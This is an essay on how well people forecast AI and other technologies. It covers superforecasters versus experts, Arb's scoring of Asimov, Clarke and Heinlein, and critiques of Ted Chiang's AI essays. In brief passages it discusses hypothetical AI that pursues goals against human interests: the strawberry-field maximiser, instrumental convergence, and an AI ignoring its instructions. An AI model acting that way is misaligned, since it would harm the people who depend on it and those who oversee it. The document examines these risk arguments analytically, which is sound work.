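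### Base rates, selection and the lack of precedent

The superforecasters can point out that predictions of enormous change from a new technology have usually been wrong. McCluskey's sceptical teammates recalled that the internet did less for economic growth than its enthusiasts promised, and several teams noted the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI. No technology has yet come close to killing everyone. On this view, anyone who proposes an exception should provide strong evidence, and a chain of plausible steps is not enough.

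They can also question who the experts were. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk. People who think a danger is remote seldom spend their careers on it, so a panel of those who study it will over-represent people who think it is serious. This is a good reason to doubt that the 3% represents AI researchers in general, but it does not show that the figure is too high. The much larger surveys of AI researchers, most of whose respondents had not made risk their profession, found medians of 5% and 10%, though for a broader outcome. Selection can also keep well-informed people in the field, since someone who studies a danger and finds good evidence for it has a reason to stay.

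Specialists can answer that base rates help only when the future resembles the past. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observed that the two groups agreed closely wherever there was a clear historical record. Both expected the World Health Organization to keep declaring emergencies at its past rate, for instance, and they gave nearly the same forecasts of global warming. They disagreed about things that have never happened, where the superforecasters' usual method has the least data to draw on. The superforecasters' record also comes from short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, and on AI, where the two groups disagree most, the superforecasters have made the larger errors. They expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but according to a 2023 leak, GPT-4 cost $63 million.

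The specialists' reply is strong on the pace of AI but much weaker on its consequences. They have no precedent to base their figure on either, and neither the Olympiad nor any benchmark has tested their belief that a very capable AI would turn against people and succeed. Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, lowered it to between 20% and 25% after reading the results. He said he would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account had not made the sceptics' arguments sound so familiar and poor. A reader who is less confident in judging those arguments has less reason to hold an estimate that far from both groups' estimates.

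Neither group treated its estimate as a reason to ignore AI. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various catastrophes, both gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. One sceptic in the later collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

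## Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein: science-fiction writers' forecasts scored

Superforecasters have the least evidence to work from when an event has no precedent. Science-fiction writers describe such events for a living, and some people think this makes them good judges of how technology will develop. Brain Pickings' *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) cites the usual examples, such as Isaac Asimov's prediction of online education and Douglas Adams's of electronic books. It argues that so many correct predictions can't be luck, and adds that many of the greatest writers had serious scientific training. If this is right, it should make Ramez Naam and Ted Chiang, who both write science fiction, more credible when they comment on AI.

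A list of a writer's correct predictions cannot show how good he was at forecasting, because it leaves out the wrong ones. Asimov himself denied having any gift for prediction. According to the British magazine Big Issue, he used to tell how his story *Everest*, which predicted that no climber would reach the top of the mountain, came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing did so. In 2022 Arb, the consultancy that had reviewed the evidence on superforecasters, tried to collect both the right and wrong predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

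### How Arb chose and scored the predictions

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that nobody can make useful predictions so far ahead. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to check people whose predictions were somewhat like those about AI, but who were not famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it and took the three names that came up. This method avoids the worst cherry-picking, but perhaps not all of it, because writers whose predictions soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to stay famous.

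Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb gathered 475 files of non-fiction books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction output. They searched the files by pattern-matching and by hand, and paid contractors to help score the hundreds of predictions they found. A prediction earned 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient", with no trend to go on). They separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture.

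Most of the predictions had no date. Arb generally assigned these the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions, so it set a deadline of 1997 for many of Clarke's undated claims from 1960.

The table shows how many predictions were right, out of those Arb marked as either right or wrong. It covers only predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
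|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About technology itself | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult (4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, dated and about technology | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

Even Heinlein, who did worst, had 19 hits, enough for an article presenting him as a prophet.

Hindsight may have biased the difficulty ratings. Asimov and Clarke did better on their difficult predictions than on their predictions as a whole, which is odd if the ratings measured how hard the predictions were to get right. The scorers had to judge in 2022 how surprising a claim had been decades earlier, and they knew how it had turned out. They may have been more willing to call a strange claim prescient if they knew it had come true.

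### A hit, a miss and an ambiguous case

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works". Arb marked this as right. It is an excellent forecast because Asimov gave a date and specified what would not have happened as well as what would. Many people in the 1960s expected astronauts to reach Mars much sooner.

In the same set of predictions, Asimov said ground vehicles would increasingly travel "a foot or two off the ground", and Arb marked this as wrong. A hovercraft had first crossed the English Channel in 1959, so Asimov may have mistaken a promising new machine for the start of a trend.

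The ambiguous forecast, from a book published under Clarke's name in 1986, was that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Arb gave this 1 point in its scoring sheet, with the comment "Not right but not totally wrong". By 2019 programs could beat the best human players at Go and write fluent paragraphs, but they could not do most people's jobs. "Flirting" and "beginnings" are so vague that it is hard to say what would have made the claim false.

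People can disagree about clearer claims too. In 1960 Clarke wrote that surgeons would one day operate "a world away from their patients", and that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. Arb marked this as wrong because remote surgery was "rare and dodgy", while Big Issue presents Clarke's similar 1964 forecast as an example of uncanny foresight. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg, so Clarke was right that remote surgery was possible, though so far he has been wrong that every hospital would have it.

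### Training and accuracy

Asimov had a doctorate in biochemistry, and Clarke had a degree in physics and mathematics. Heinlein graduated from the US Naval Academy and worked as a naval engineer. Asimov and Clarke scored better than Heinlein, but three people are far too few to show that their science degrees were the reason.

The individual predictions don't show a simple link between training and accuracy either. Many of Clarke's were about rockets, which he knew well, and some were calculations more than guesses. In 1950 he worked out that rocket motors might eventually reach exhaust speeds of 4 to 4.5 kilometres a second, which proved correct. But he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky found many of Clarke's correct predictions unimpressive because they said only that progress would not be very exciting. Asimov's best predictions, about Mars and about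 telephones with screens for reading documents, had nothing to do with his own field, biochemistry.

Heinlein's method may explain the accuracy of his forecasts better than his training does. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* describes a 1952 article in which he compared his own time with 1900 and projected the curve of human achievement to 2000. Extending every curve works only where the curves continue, and Heinlein's forecasts about space travel did badly.

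Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all less accurate about the economy and culture than about technology in Arb's data. Subtracting the second row of the table from the first leaves these economic and cultural predictions, of which Asimov got 12 of 37 right (32%), Clarke 44 of 110 (40%) and Heinlein 5 of 26 (19%). These results give no reason to trust science-fiction writers more on a technology's social effects than on the technology itself, despite the saying, often credited to the novelist Frederik Pohl, that a good story should predict not the automobile but the traffic jam. The three may have done better in their fiction, which Arb did not score.

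### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the three together "fine". He admitted that he had no benchmark for a good score and that others might reasonably disagree. He saw the three writers as guessing casually, without probabilities and with little stated reasoning, yet two of them got nearly half of their long-range predictions right. He argued that people who spend thousands of hours on forecasts about AI ought to do better, and that even if they only do as well, a claim as important as theirs deserves attention. Leech (2022) was less positive in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judging that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

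Dan Luu, a software engineer, criticized both the scoring and Karnofsky's reading of it in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He objected first that Karnofsky had left out near misses, which Luu thought should count as wrong. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, so the exact effect of that change can't be calculated. At most, if the whole category counts as wrong, the overall share of correct predictions falls to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Asimov's share on technology falls from 73% to 48%.

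Luu's second, more serious objection is that some of the "hits" were hardly predictions. Arb marked as right a question about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and a statement that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. It also credited Clarke with predicting 3D printing because he wrote that we "may one day" have machines that organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards". A claim that something may happen one day cannot be proved wrong, and 3D printers do not build things from atoms. Luu concluded that these hit rates are not comparable with those of people who make precise forecasts.

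A strict reading can be unfair in the other direction, because it misses some predictions that came true under a different name. Leech recalls that he often smirked at a claim from the 1950s before realising that this had happened. Luu also conceded that the three novelists still did significantly better than the professional futurists he had scored himself, whom he took from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Since he marked more strictly than Arb, the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

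In Luu's study, the people who predicted well knew their subject deeply. One of his examples is Bill Gates, who foresaw in internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s how the internet would change the software business. Luu picked these examples from memory because he already thought they were good, and the memos included no dates he could score. Still, when critics told Gates in 2015 that AI researchers knew better, he arguably had a better record on the future of computing than most people who predicted it for a living.

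Luu also accused Karnofsky of making errors that all favoured his conclusion. Karnofsky had described Kurzweil's record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", based partly on a volunteer project that rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". This doesn't refute Karnofsky's modest claim about the three novelists, but readers should bear in mind that he was defending a view he already held.

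### Later re-scoring

Arb offered critics $5 for each cell in its spreadsheet that they got it to correct, and it did change some. It had marked Heinlein as right for predicting that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, but changed this to ambiguous after a reader objected. It also lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's forecast that satellites would put people in instant contact anywhere on Earth, although Karnofsky still thought the forecast impressive. The novelist Wright disagreed with an earlier critic's marks for Heinlein's twenty predictions of 1950, so he regraded them in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, from A for a bull's-eye to D for a clear miss.

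Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, tried to replace the human scorers with language models. He tested OpenAI's o1 model on one newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 10 of these and gave 7 of the 10 the same score as Arb. This is a promising way to save labour, since Arb's study took about eight weeks of one person's time. It is less useful as a check on Arb's judgement, because the model's scores were generally harsher until Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

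### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

People who think that novelists see further than specialists often cite atomic energy. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" that destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors set up a world government. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called atomic power "moonshine". Stuart Russell liked to recall this failed forecast. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel in 1932, then thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

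Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired charged particles at atoms. A nucleus repels such particles and nearly all of them miss, so the method uses far more energy than it releases. He was right about that method, and wrong to suppose that there would be no other. Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932 and which has no charge. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and the split released two more neutrons, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. The number doubles each time, and after 80 rounds it is

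2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If each split led on average to fewer than one further split, the reaction would die out. Szilard did not know which element would work, and one of his early candidates, beryllium, was wrong. Physicists could build on his idea only after chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons split uranium.

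Wells described none of this. His bombs contain an invented element, Carolinum, which keeps exploding and loses half its force every seventeen days. He had trained in biology and took his physics from *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular book by Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had once worked with Rutherford. In this case, therefore, two experts disagreed, and Wells had read the one who was right.

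Wells raised the possibility of a weapon that one aeroplane could carry and that could ruin a city, and he described how such weapons would change politics. Szilard later said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Wells's political forecast was only partly right, since two cities were destroyed but no world government followed.

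Wells made a great many other forecasts. In *Anticipations* (1901) he wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. Thirteen years later, German submarines were sinking British warships. People remember the bombs because they came true, and with enough writers at work something was bound to. Suppose that novelists publish 300 bold forecasts and each has a 1% chance of coming true by luck. The chance of at least one hit is then

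1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A single hit, picked out afterwards, says almost nothing about the person who made it.

### Imagining a danger and estimating its probability

In a later preface to *The World Set Free*, Wells wrote that he had set his war in 1956 partly to give the chemists time to release atomic energy, and that 2056 might have done as well. That difference hardly matters to the novel, but it mattered more than anything else in the book to a government deciding in 1939 whether to pay for atomic research.

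A writer can imagine a danger by working out one coherent course of events, but a forecaster estimating its probability has to compare it with everything else that could happen and divide 100% among the possibilities. Skill at fiction can even hinder forecasting, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A story that needs three independent events, each as likely as not, has a 12.5% chance of coming true, however natural the writer makes them seem. Tetlock's open-minded "foxes" made this mistake when they gave too much probability to detailed stories about the break-up of Canada.

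The French armed forces ministry used science-fiction writers without needing them to judge how likely events were. In 2019 it announced the Red Team Défense, a group of about ten writers and artists, and asked them to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060 that military planners might overlook. Even a scenario that never happens can be useful if it helps planners find a weakness they can repair. Officers and scientists worked with the group to keep the stories coherent. In one published scenario, people driven from their homes by rising seas form a pirate nation. In another, citizens live inside digital bubbles that show each group a different reality, so the army struggles to evacuate a city whose residents no longer agree on what is happening. The ministry kept other scenarios secret.

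Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mostly gave no probabilities either, and Karnofsky deliberately did not ask Arb to work out how confident they had been. Yet confidence makes a large difference to how much a reader should rely on them. If Clarke had put 47% on each of his predictions, his Brier score would have been 0.25, the same as tossing a coin. If he had put 90% on each, it would have been

0.47 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.53 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.43

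which is much worse. Professional futurists have the same weakness. Karnofsky cites a review of *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45% of them accurate, close to Asimov's and Clarke's share. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought the authors had written as if they were 90% to 95% sure.

Adding a number to a forecast does not fix this if the number is a guess. Luu examined a model behind some of the AI forecasts that Karnofsky trusted more than the novelists' predictions. Its probability of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was 34% if computing stopped getting cheaper and 88% if it became free. Because the probability depended so heavily on the future price of computing, Luu complained that the person who had estimated that price was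 not an expert on computer chips.

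## Ted Chiang's essays on AI

Arb could judge whether the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right or wrong. Ted Chiang mostly argues against other people's predictions, so his essays on AI need a different kind of test. He is perhaps the most celebrated science-fiction writer alive, with four Hugo and four Nebula awards, the genre's best-known prizes. *We Have Built a Giant Treadmill That We Can’t Get Off* (2023) puts his output at a dozen and a half stories in three decades. One became the film *Arrival*. Another, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, is about people who raise robots as children.

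Published biographies usually credit Chiang with a degree in computer science and a career as a technical writer. That background would help him understand how a program works, but it is not a research record in machine learning, economics or the philosophy of mind, all of which his essays cover. In a 2023 profile in TIME, he rejected the suggestion that deflating technologists' stories gave him "any kind of moral authority". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik have both drawn on his work to explain AI. When Crockett asked him why in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025), he replied that Mitchell and Gopnik might be outliers among scientists.

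The table groups Chiang's five main essays by the kind of claim each mostly makes. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built on one.

| Essay | Main claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) | Technology leaders who fear AI are describing their own companies | Social criticism |
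| *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) | An intelligence explosion will probably never come | Forecast |
| *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) | A language model holds a degraded copy of the text it learned from | Technical description |
| *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023) | Even obedient AI will help companies make people's lives worse | Social criticism |
| *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026) | Language models have no inner experience | Philosophy |

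### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the first essay, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and becomes so good at it that it covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that a company which pursues market share and ignores everything else already behaves like this. He wrote that technology leaders had imagined "a devil in their own image", a phrase that Salon (2017) singled out in a sympathetic account. He thought that both they and the imaginary machine lacked insight, the ability to notice that one has been carried away by a goal. The essay closes by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism but not to abandon it, in a passage that a reader quoted in the online discussion *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017).

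Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had listed worried AI researchers in 2015, answered on Slate Star Codex with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He thought the resemblance was real. Companies push relentlessly towards profit, much as evolution pushes towards reproduction, and both can ignore most of what people value. Many Facebook employees know that users enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objected, however, that a resemblance between two things cannot show that one of them is harmless or imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants in many ways, but this does not mean that engineers will never build a fusion power plant.

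He also objected, as a psychiatrist, to Chiang's diagnosis that billionaires were projecting their own faults onto machines. Amateur therapists, he wrote, hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. The psychology of technology billionaires also cannot explain where the worry about AI came from, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed it before Silicon Valley took it up.

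Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to examine it. That is a fair description of most of the essay, but another reader pointed out that Chiang also made one direct argument about AI. He wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a genie that solves the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody can understand. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the argument that even a theorem-proving machine would have a reason to take resources that people need. This makes the mathematician a less reassuring example than Chiang supposed, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine.

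Chiang's appeal to insight has a similar weakness. He wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that endless strawberry fields are in nobody's interest. But a machine could realise this and carry on if it wasn't built to serve anyone's interest. Chiang himself asked Crockett why large corporations behave so much worse than most of the people who work for them. If an organisation of thoughtful people can pursue a harmful goal, a thoughtful machine might too, so his criticism of companies supports the fear he was arguing against.

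The essay did not convince every specialist in its own subject either. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), by an economist who loves Chiang's fiction, calls it "an incoherent mess". One economist cannot speak for the profession, but social criticism also has specialists, and essayists can write outside their expertise on economics as easily as on computer science.

### Whether computers can make themselves smarter

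In his 2021 *New Yorker* essay, Chiang argued that an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely one examines the assumptions behind it, according to Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. In a passage that de Vries quotes and mostly accepts in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang wrote that improvements can build on one another, but that this happens across human civilisation rather than within an individual. People today can do more than people in the eleventh century could because they inherited writing, mathematics, instruments and the work of millions of others, not because anyone studied and redesigned their own brain. A single program that rewrites itself into a genius would have none of this to build on.

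A blogger called cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, thought Chiang's essay showed "a layman's understanding", but admitted to knowing only somewhat more than the average person. Some specialists share Chiang's conclusion. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought his case worth a long rebuttal. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes the sensible point that a bad argument stays bad even if its conclusion is true. A later philosophical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims: there is some quantity, such as the general intelligence of AI systems; it will grow at an accelerating rate; and this growth will cause a break in human history.

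Evidence from 2026 is mainly relevant to the claim about accelerating growth. Anthropic reported that AI progress was speeding up, but Benjamin Todd and Ramez Naam did not find that AI had caused a large acceleration, let alone doubled the pace of research.

These findings fit together better than they seem to. Suppose that AI helps with a fraction f of the time that research takes, and does that part s times as fast. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

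1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

In an invented example, programming takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it five times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5. Even if programming became instant, the factor would be only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, because people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. AI can double the pace only if it speeds up at least half of the work. A company can therefore truthfully report enormous gains in programming while its research as a whole speeds up modestly.

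So far, the development of AI roughly fits Chiang's account. AI systems have become tools in a large collective effort that includes thousands of researchers, chip factories and a published literature, and no program has transformed itself alone. His title is hard to defend if taken literally, since computers now plainly help to make computers smarter. But his distinction between individuals and civilisations is less reassuring than he thought, because it doesn't require people to do most of a civilisation's work. If AI systems took over the programming and then the choice of experiments and their interpretation, the whole effort could accelerate without any single program understanding itself. It would count against Chiang's view if the pace of research doubled and kept rising while the human share of the work shrank.

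His forecast is also hard to score because it has no date. The essay's subtitle says that the singularity "will probably never come", but a reader commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* remembered the essay as claiming that computers will never improve themselves. Headlines encourage such mistakes, and writers often do not choose them. Chiang told Crockett that someone else had named his essay "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", and that he might have called it "Why AI Won't Make Art Easy to Make", which is a much weaker claim.

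### The "blurry JPEG"

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Chiang compared the program to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a file format that makes photographs smaller by throwing away detail. A search engine gives people the exact words of a page and a link to it. Chiang told Crockett that a language model rephrases what was on many pages, like someone who has read the answer to a question without really understanding it. He told TIME that he doubted anyone could stop the models from making things up while keeping their correct answers, because he did not think different processes produced the two.

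Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG was an excellent warning to users in 2023, because it explained why a fluent answer could be false and should be checked against the source. A reader of the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog suggested an even better comparison, the compression format JBIG2. In 2013, some Xerox machines that used it replaced a 6 with an 8 when copying a document, and the wrong digit looked sharp. A language model's mistakes are more like that than like a blur, because nothing on the page shows that they are mistakes.

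Chiang's comparison is less helpful for understanding what a model can learn. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A program with too little space to store every answer could keep a rough copy of the table, which would be blurry in Chiang's sense. Or it could keep the rule for carrying digits, which takes up hardly any space, gives exact answers and works on numbers that were not in the table. Both methods are compression, so people can't tell just from knowing that a model compresses text how much of what it keeps is rules and how much is blurred facts. They have to test it.

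In *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on machine minds and admires Chiang's fiction, describes a failed prediction that Chiang drew from the analogy. He recalls that Chiang expected AI companies to keep machine-written text out of the training of later models, because learning from it would be like photocopying a photocopy. Within a couple of years, companies were routinely training their best models on such text, and careful testing showed that it could improve them.

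Chiang's photocopy comparison fails when developers check a model's output before training on it, because photocopying involves no checking. Suppose a model gets three in ten mathematics problems right. If its developers have it attempt thousands of problems, check the answers and train the next model only on the correct ones, the new training material is much better than the old model's average work. The check adds information that the old model's answers did not contain. Without such selection, Chiang's worry about copies of copies is still reasonable.

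He made a bolder technical claim in January 2025, when he told Crockett that more data and computing power were bringing diminishing returns. He said language models could get better at reproducing patterns but would not become capable of "actual reasoning", and that the problem seemed fundamental to their architecture. Six months later, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Shevlin says someone who relied on the JPEG analogy would also have been badly placed to expect new mathematical proofs or reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

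People who defend the analogy can reply that Chiang was talking about where to go for information. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but a false date in a biography looks just like a true one. A system may win medals and still invent the date. He also said that giving an unreliable program reliable tools does not make the program reliable, and this is correct as far as it goes. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker rejects the bad ones, the chance of ending up with at least one valid proof is

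1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The checker doesn't improve the model, but readers can trust the proofs that pass it. Chiang's warning holds where no such checker exists, as with most questions about history or medicine that people ask a chatbot. Even Shevlin agrees that Chiang correctly predicted the flood of worthless machine-written text in the essay.

By 2026 Chiang accepted that language models might write code at a professional level, and said that programming had turned out to be a pattern-matching task that enough computing power could solve. He may be right about programming. But if every task a model masters is then counted as pattern-matching, the claim that models cannot reason rules nothing out, and nobody can use it to predict which jobs or dangers come next.

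### AI as the new McKinsey

In his second essay of 2023, Chiang asked how anyone could keep AI from filling the role of McKinsey, a consulting firm that companies often hire when they want to cut costs. He argued that even an AI that is completely obedient and repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions could do as much harm as McKinsey, because the harm comes from what clients ask for. He added that a developer could not solve the problem by selling an AI that gives only socially responsible advice, because companies would buy a competitor's product that did more for their shareholders.

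Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, called the essay excellent and quoted this argument at length. His approval carries some weight because security specialists spend their careers on systems that work as designed and still hurt people, but not a great deal, since he gave no reasons and labour economics is not his field. One of his readers objected that Chiang treats workers and shareholders as separate groups when many people are both, and that the average job was more dangerous and exhausting in 1923 than it is today. These are fair objections to Chiang's picture of the economy, but they don't bear on the argument about which AI a company would buy.

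That argument assumes that buyers care mainly about profit and that the law lets them put it first. Regulators make companies install safety equipment they would rather not pay for, and governments could impose similar duties on the use of AI. Chiang would probably agree, since TIME reports that he concluded AI would worsen inequality and weaken workers unless the structure of the economy changed.

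He later applied the same reasoning to AI safety research. He told Crockett that he was not sure the phrase "the alignment problem" referred to anything new. He asked whether we want ExxonMobil to have an AI that does exactly what its owner says, and who would buy one that does what is best for the world whatever its owner says. This is a strong argument that solving the technical problem would not be enough, but it does not show that the technical problem is unreal. An AI that ignores its instructions and acts on some other goal is a danger to ExxonMobil and everyone else, and better corporate behaviour would not by itself prevent that.

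Chiang is disputing the part of a risk estimate that concerns how institutions will behave. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on that question, so his lack of technical credentials matters least there. Olsen reports that Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it. That rule is too broad. It fits job losses and surveillance by employers well, but it fits a terrorist with an engineered virus poorly, and a government could misuse AI without any market being involved. One of the readers who defended Chiang against Alexander connected the two worries more convincingly, arguing that if companies that care only about money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, then concern about capitalism is part of concern about AI.

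### Whether language models are conscious

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long document describing the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. The company left open whether Claude has feelings. Chiang called this openness absurd in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 June. If someone asks a language model for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, he wrote, nobody supposes either man has come back to life. He argued that the helpful assistant people talk to is exactly the same kind of character.

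Chiang's experience as a fiction writer is relevant. He has spent his career writing sentences that convince readers of feelings nobody had, and he is right that convincing sentences prove very little. His critics accept this. In a reply that Shevlin attributes to staff member Rob Wiblin, the careers charity 80,000 Hours agrees that a model's text alone could never make anyone confident that the model is conscious. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness* agrees with Chiang that language models are not conscious and finds the comparison with role-play extremely useful, but denies that it proves the point.

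Chiang wrote that being open to the possibility of a conscious language model is the same as being open to the possibility that Microsoft Word is conscious. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, replied in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* that the question is whether the system producing the conversation is conscious, and that nobody serious thinks the conversation itself is. Wiblin observed that a saved document performs no computation, and that an actor playing Caesar does not feel what Caesar felt but does feel something. Chiang described a chatbot as a machine for continuing sentences. Shevlin answered that a baby is also a collection of proteins, and that one true description does not exclude another.

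Shevlin, Adelstein and Wiblin all object to Chiang's certainty that today's models are not conscious, though none of them claims that the models are. Shevlin thinks it unlikely, Adelstein's best guess is that they are not, and Wiblin says that nobody knows. Chiang's certainty would require a well-supported theory of consciousness that ruled out language models. He says that emotions need a body with stress hormones but gives little argument for this, and Adelstein complains that he never mentions any of the leading theories.

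Specialists who are sceptical of machine consciousness are much less certain than Chiang. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's observation that nobody thinks AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although its design resembles a chatbot's. Yet Seth's paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* concludes only that conscious AI is unlikely on current trends and would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, writes that conscious AI in the near term may be impossible, "but not obviously so". He points out that leading advocates of two of the main scientific theories of consciousness co-wrote a 2017 article arguing that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few changes. These advocates may be wrong, but a view they hold after years of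 work is unlikely to be as silly as the belief that Microsoft Word is conscious.

By Levy and Varley's standard, Chiang trespassed badly in this essay, because he did not engage with the state of the debate he was entering. Some specialists were sympathetic, though. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), quotes him approvingly beside a paper by Adrian de Wynter, who built a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II* and argued that other systems could show the same apparently human qualities as language models. De Wynter wants researchers to state how they would measure such qualities before they assert or deny them, so his paper gives only limited support to Chiang's essay, which contains no measurements.

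Chiang's argument about Anthropic was stronger. He said the company could not be trusted to judge whether Claude has moral status, because it makes its money from Claude and a positive answer would be ruinously expensive. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Shevlin has some sympathy for the political part of the essay, though he finds it overstated.

Adelstein gave his reasons before remarking that brilliant people often make serious errors outside their own area and telling Chiang to go back to fiction. Ingram, in *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?*, started with credentials. He said Chiang's conclusion came from "vibes", not from a background in machine intelligence or the philosophy of consciousness. He then disputed the claim that emotions need a body by describing patients who could not move an eyelid, some of whom have turned out to have rich inner lives.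 But a paralysed patient still has a body, with a heartbeat and hormones in the blood, so the example does not count against Chiang's claim.

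## Eliezer Yudkowsky: a self-taught theorist of AI risk

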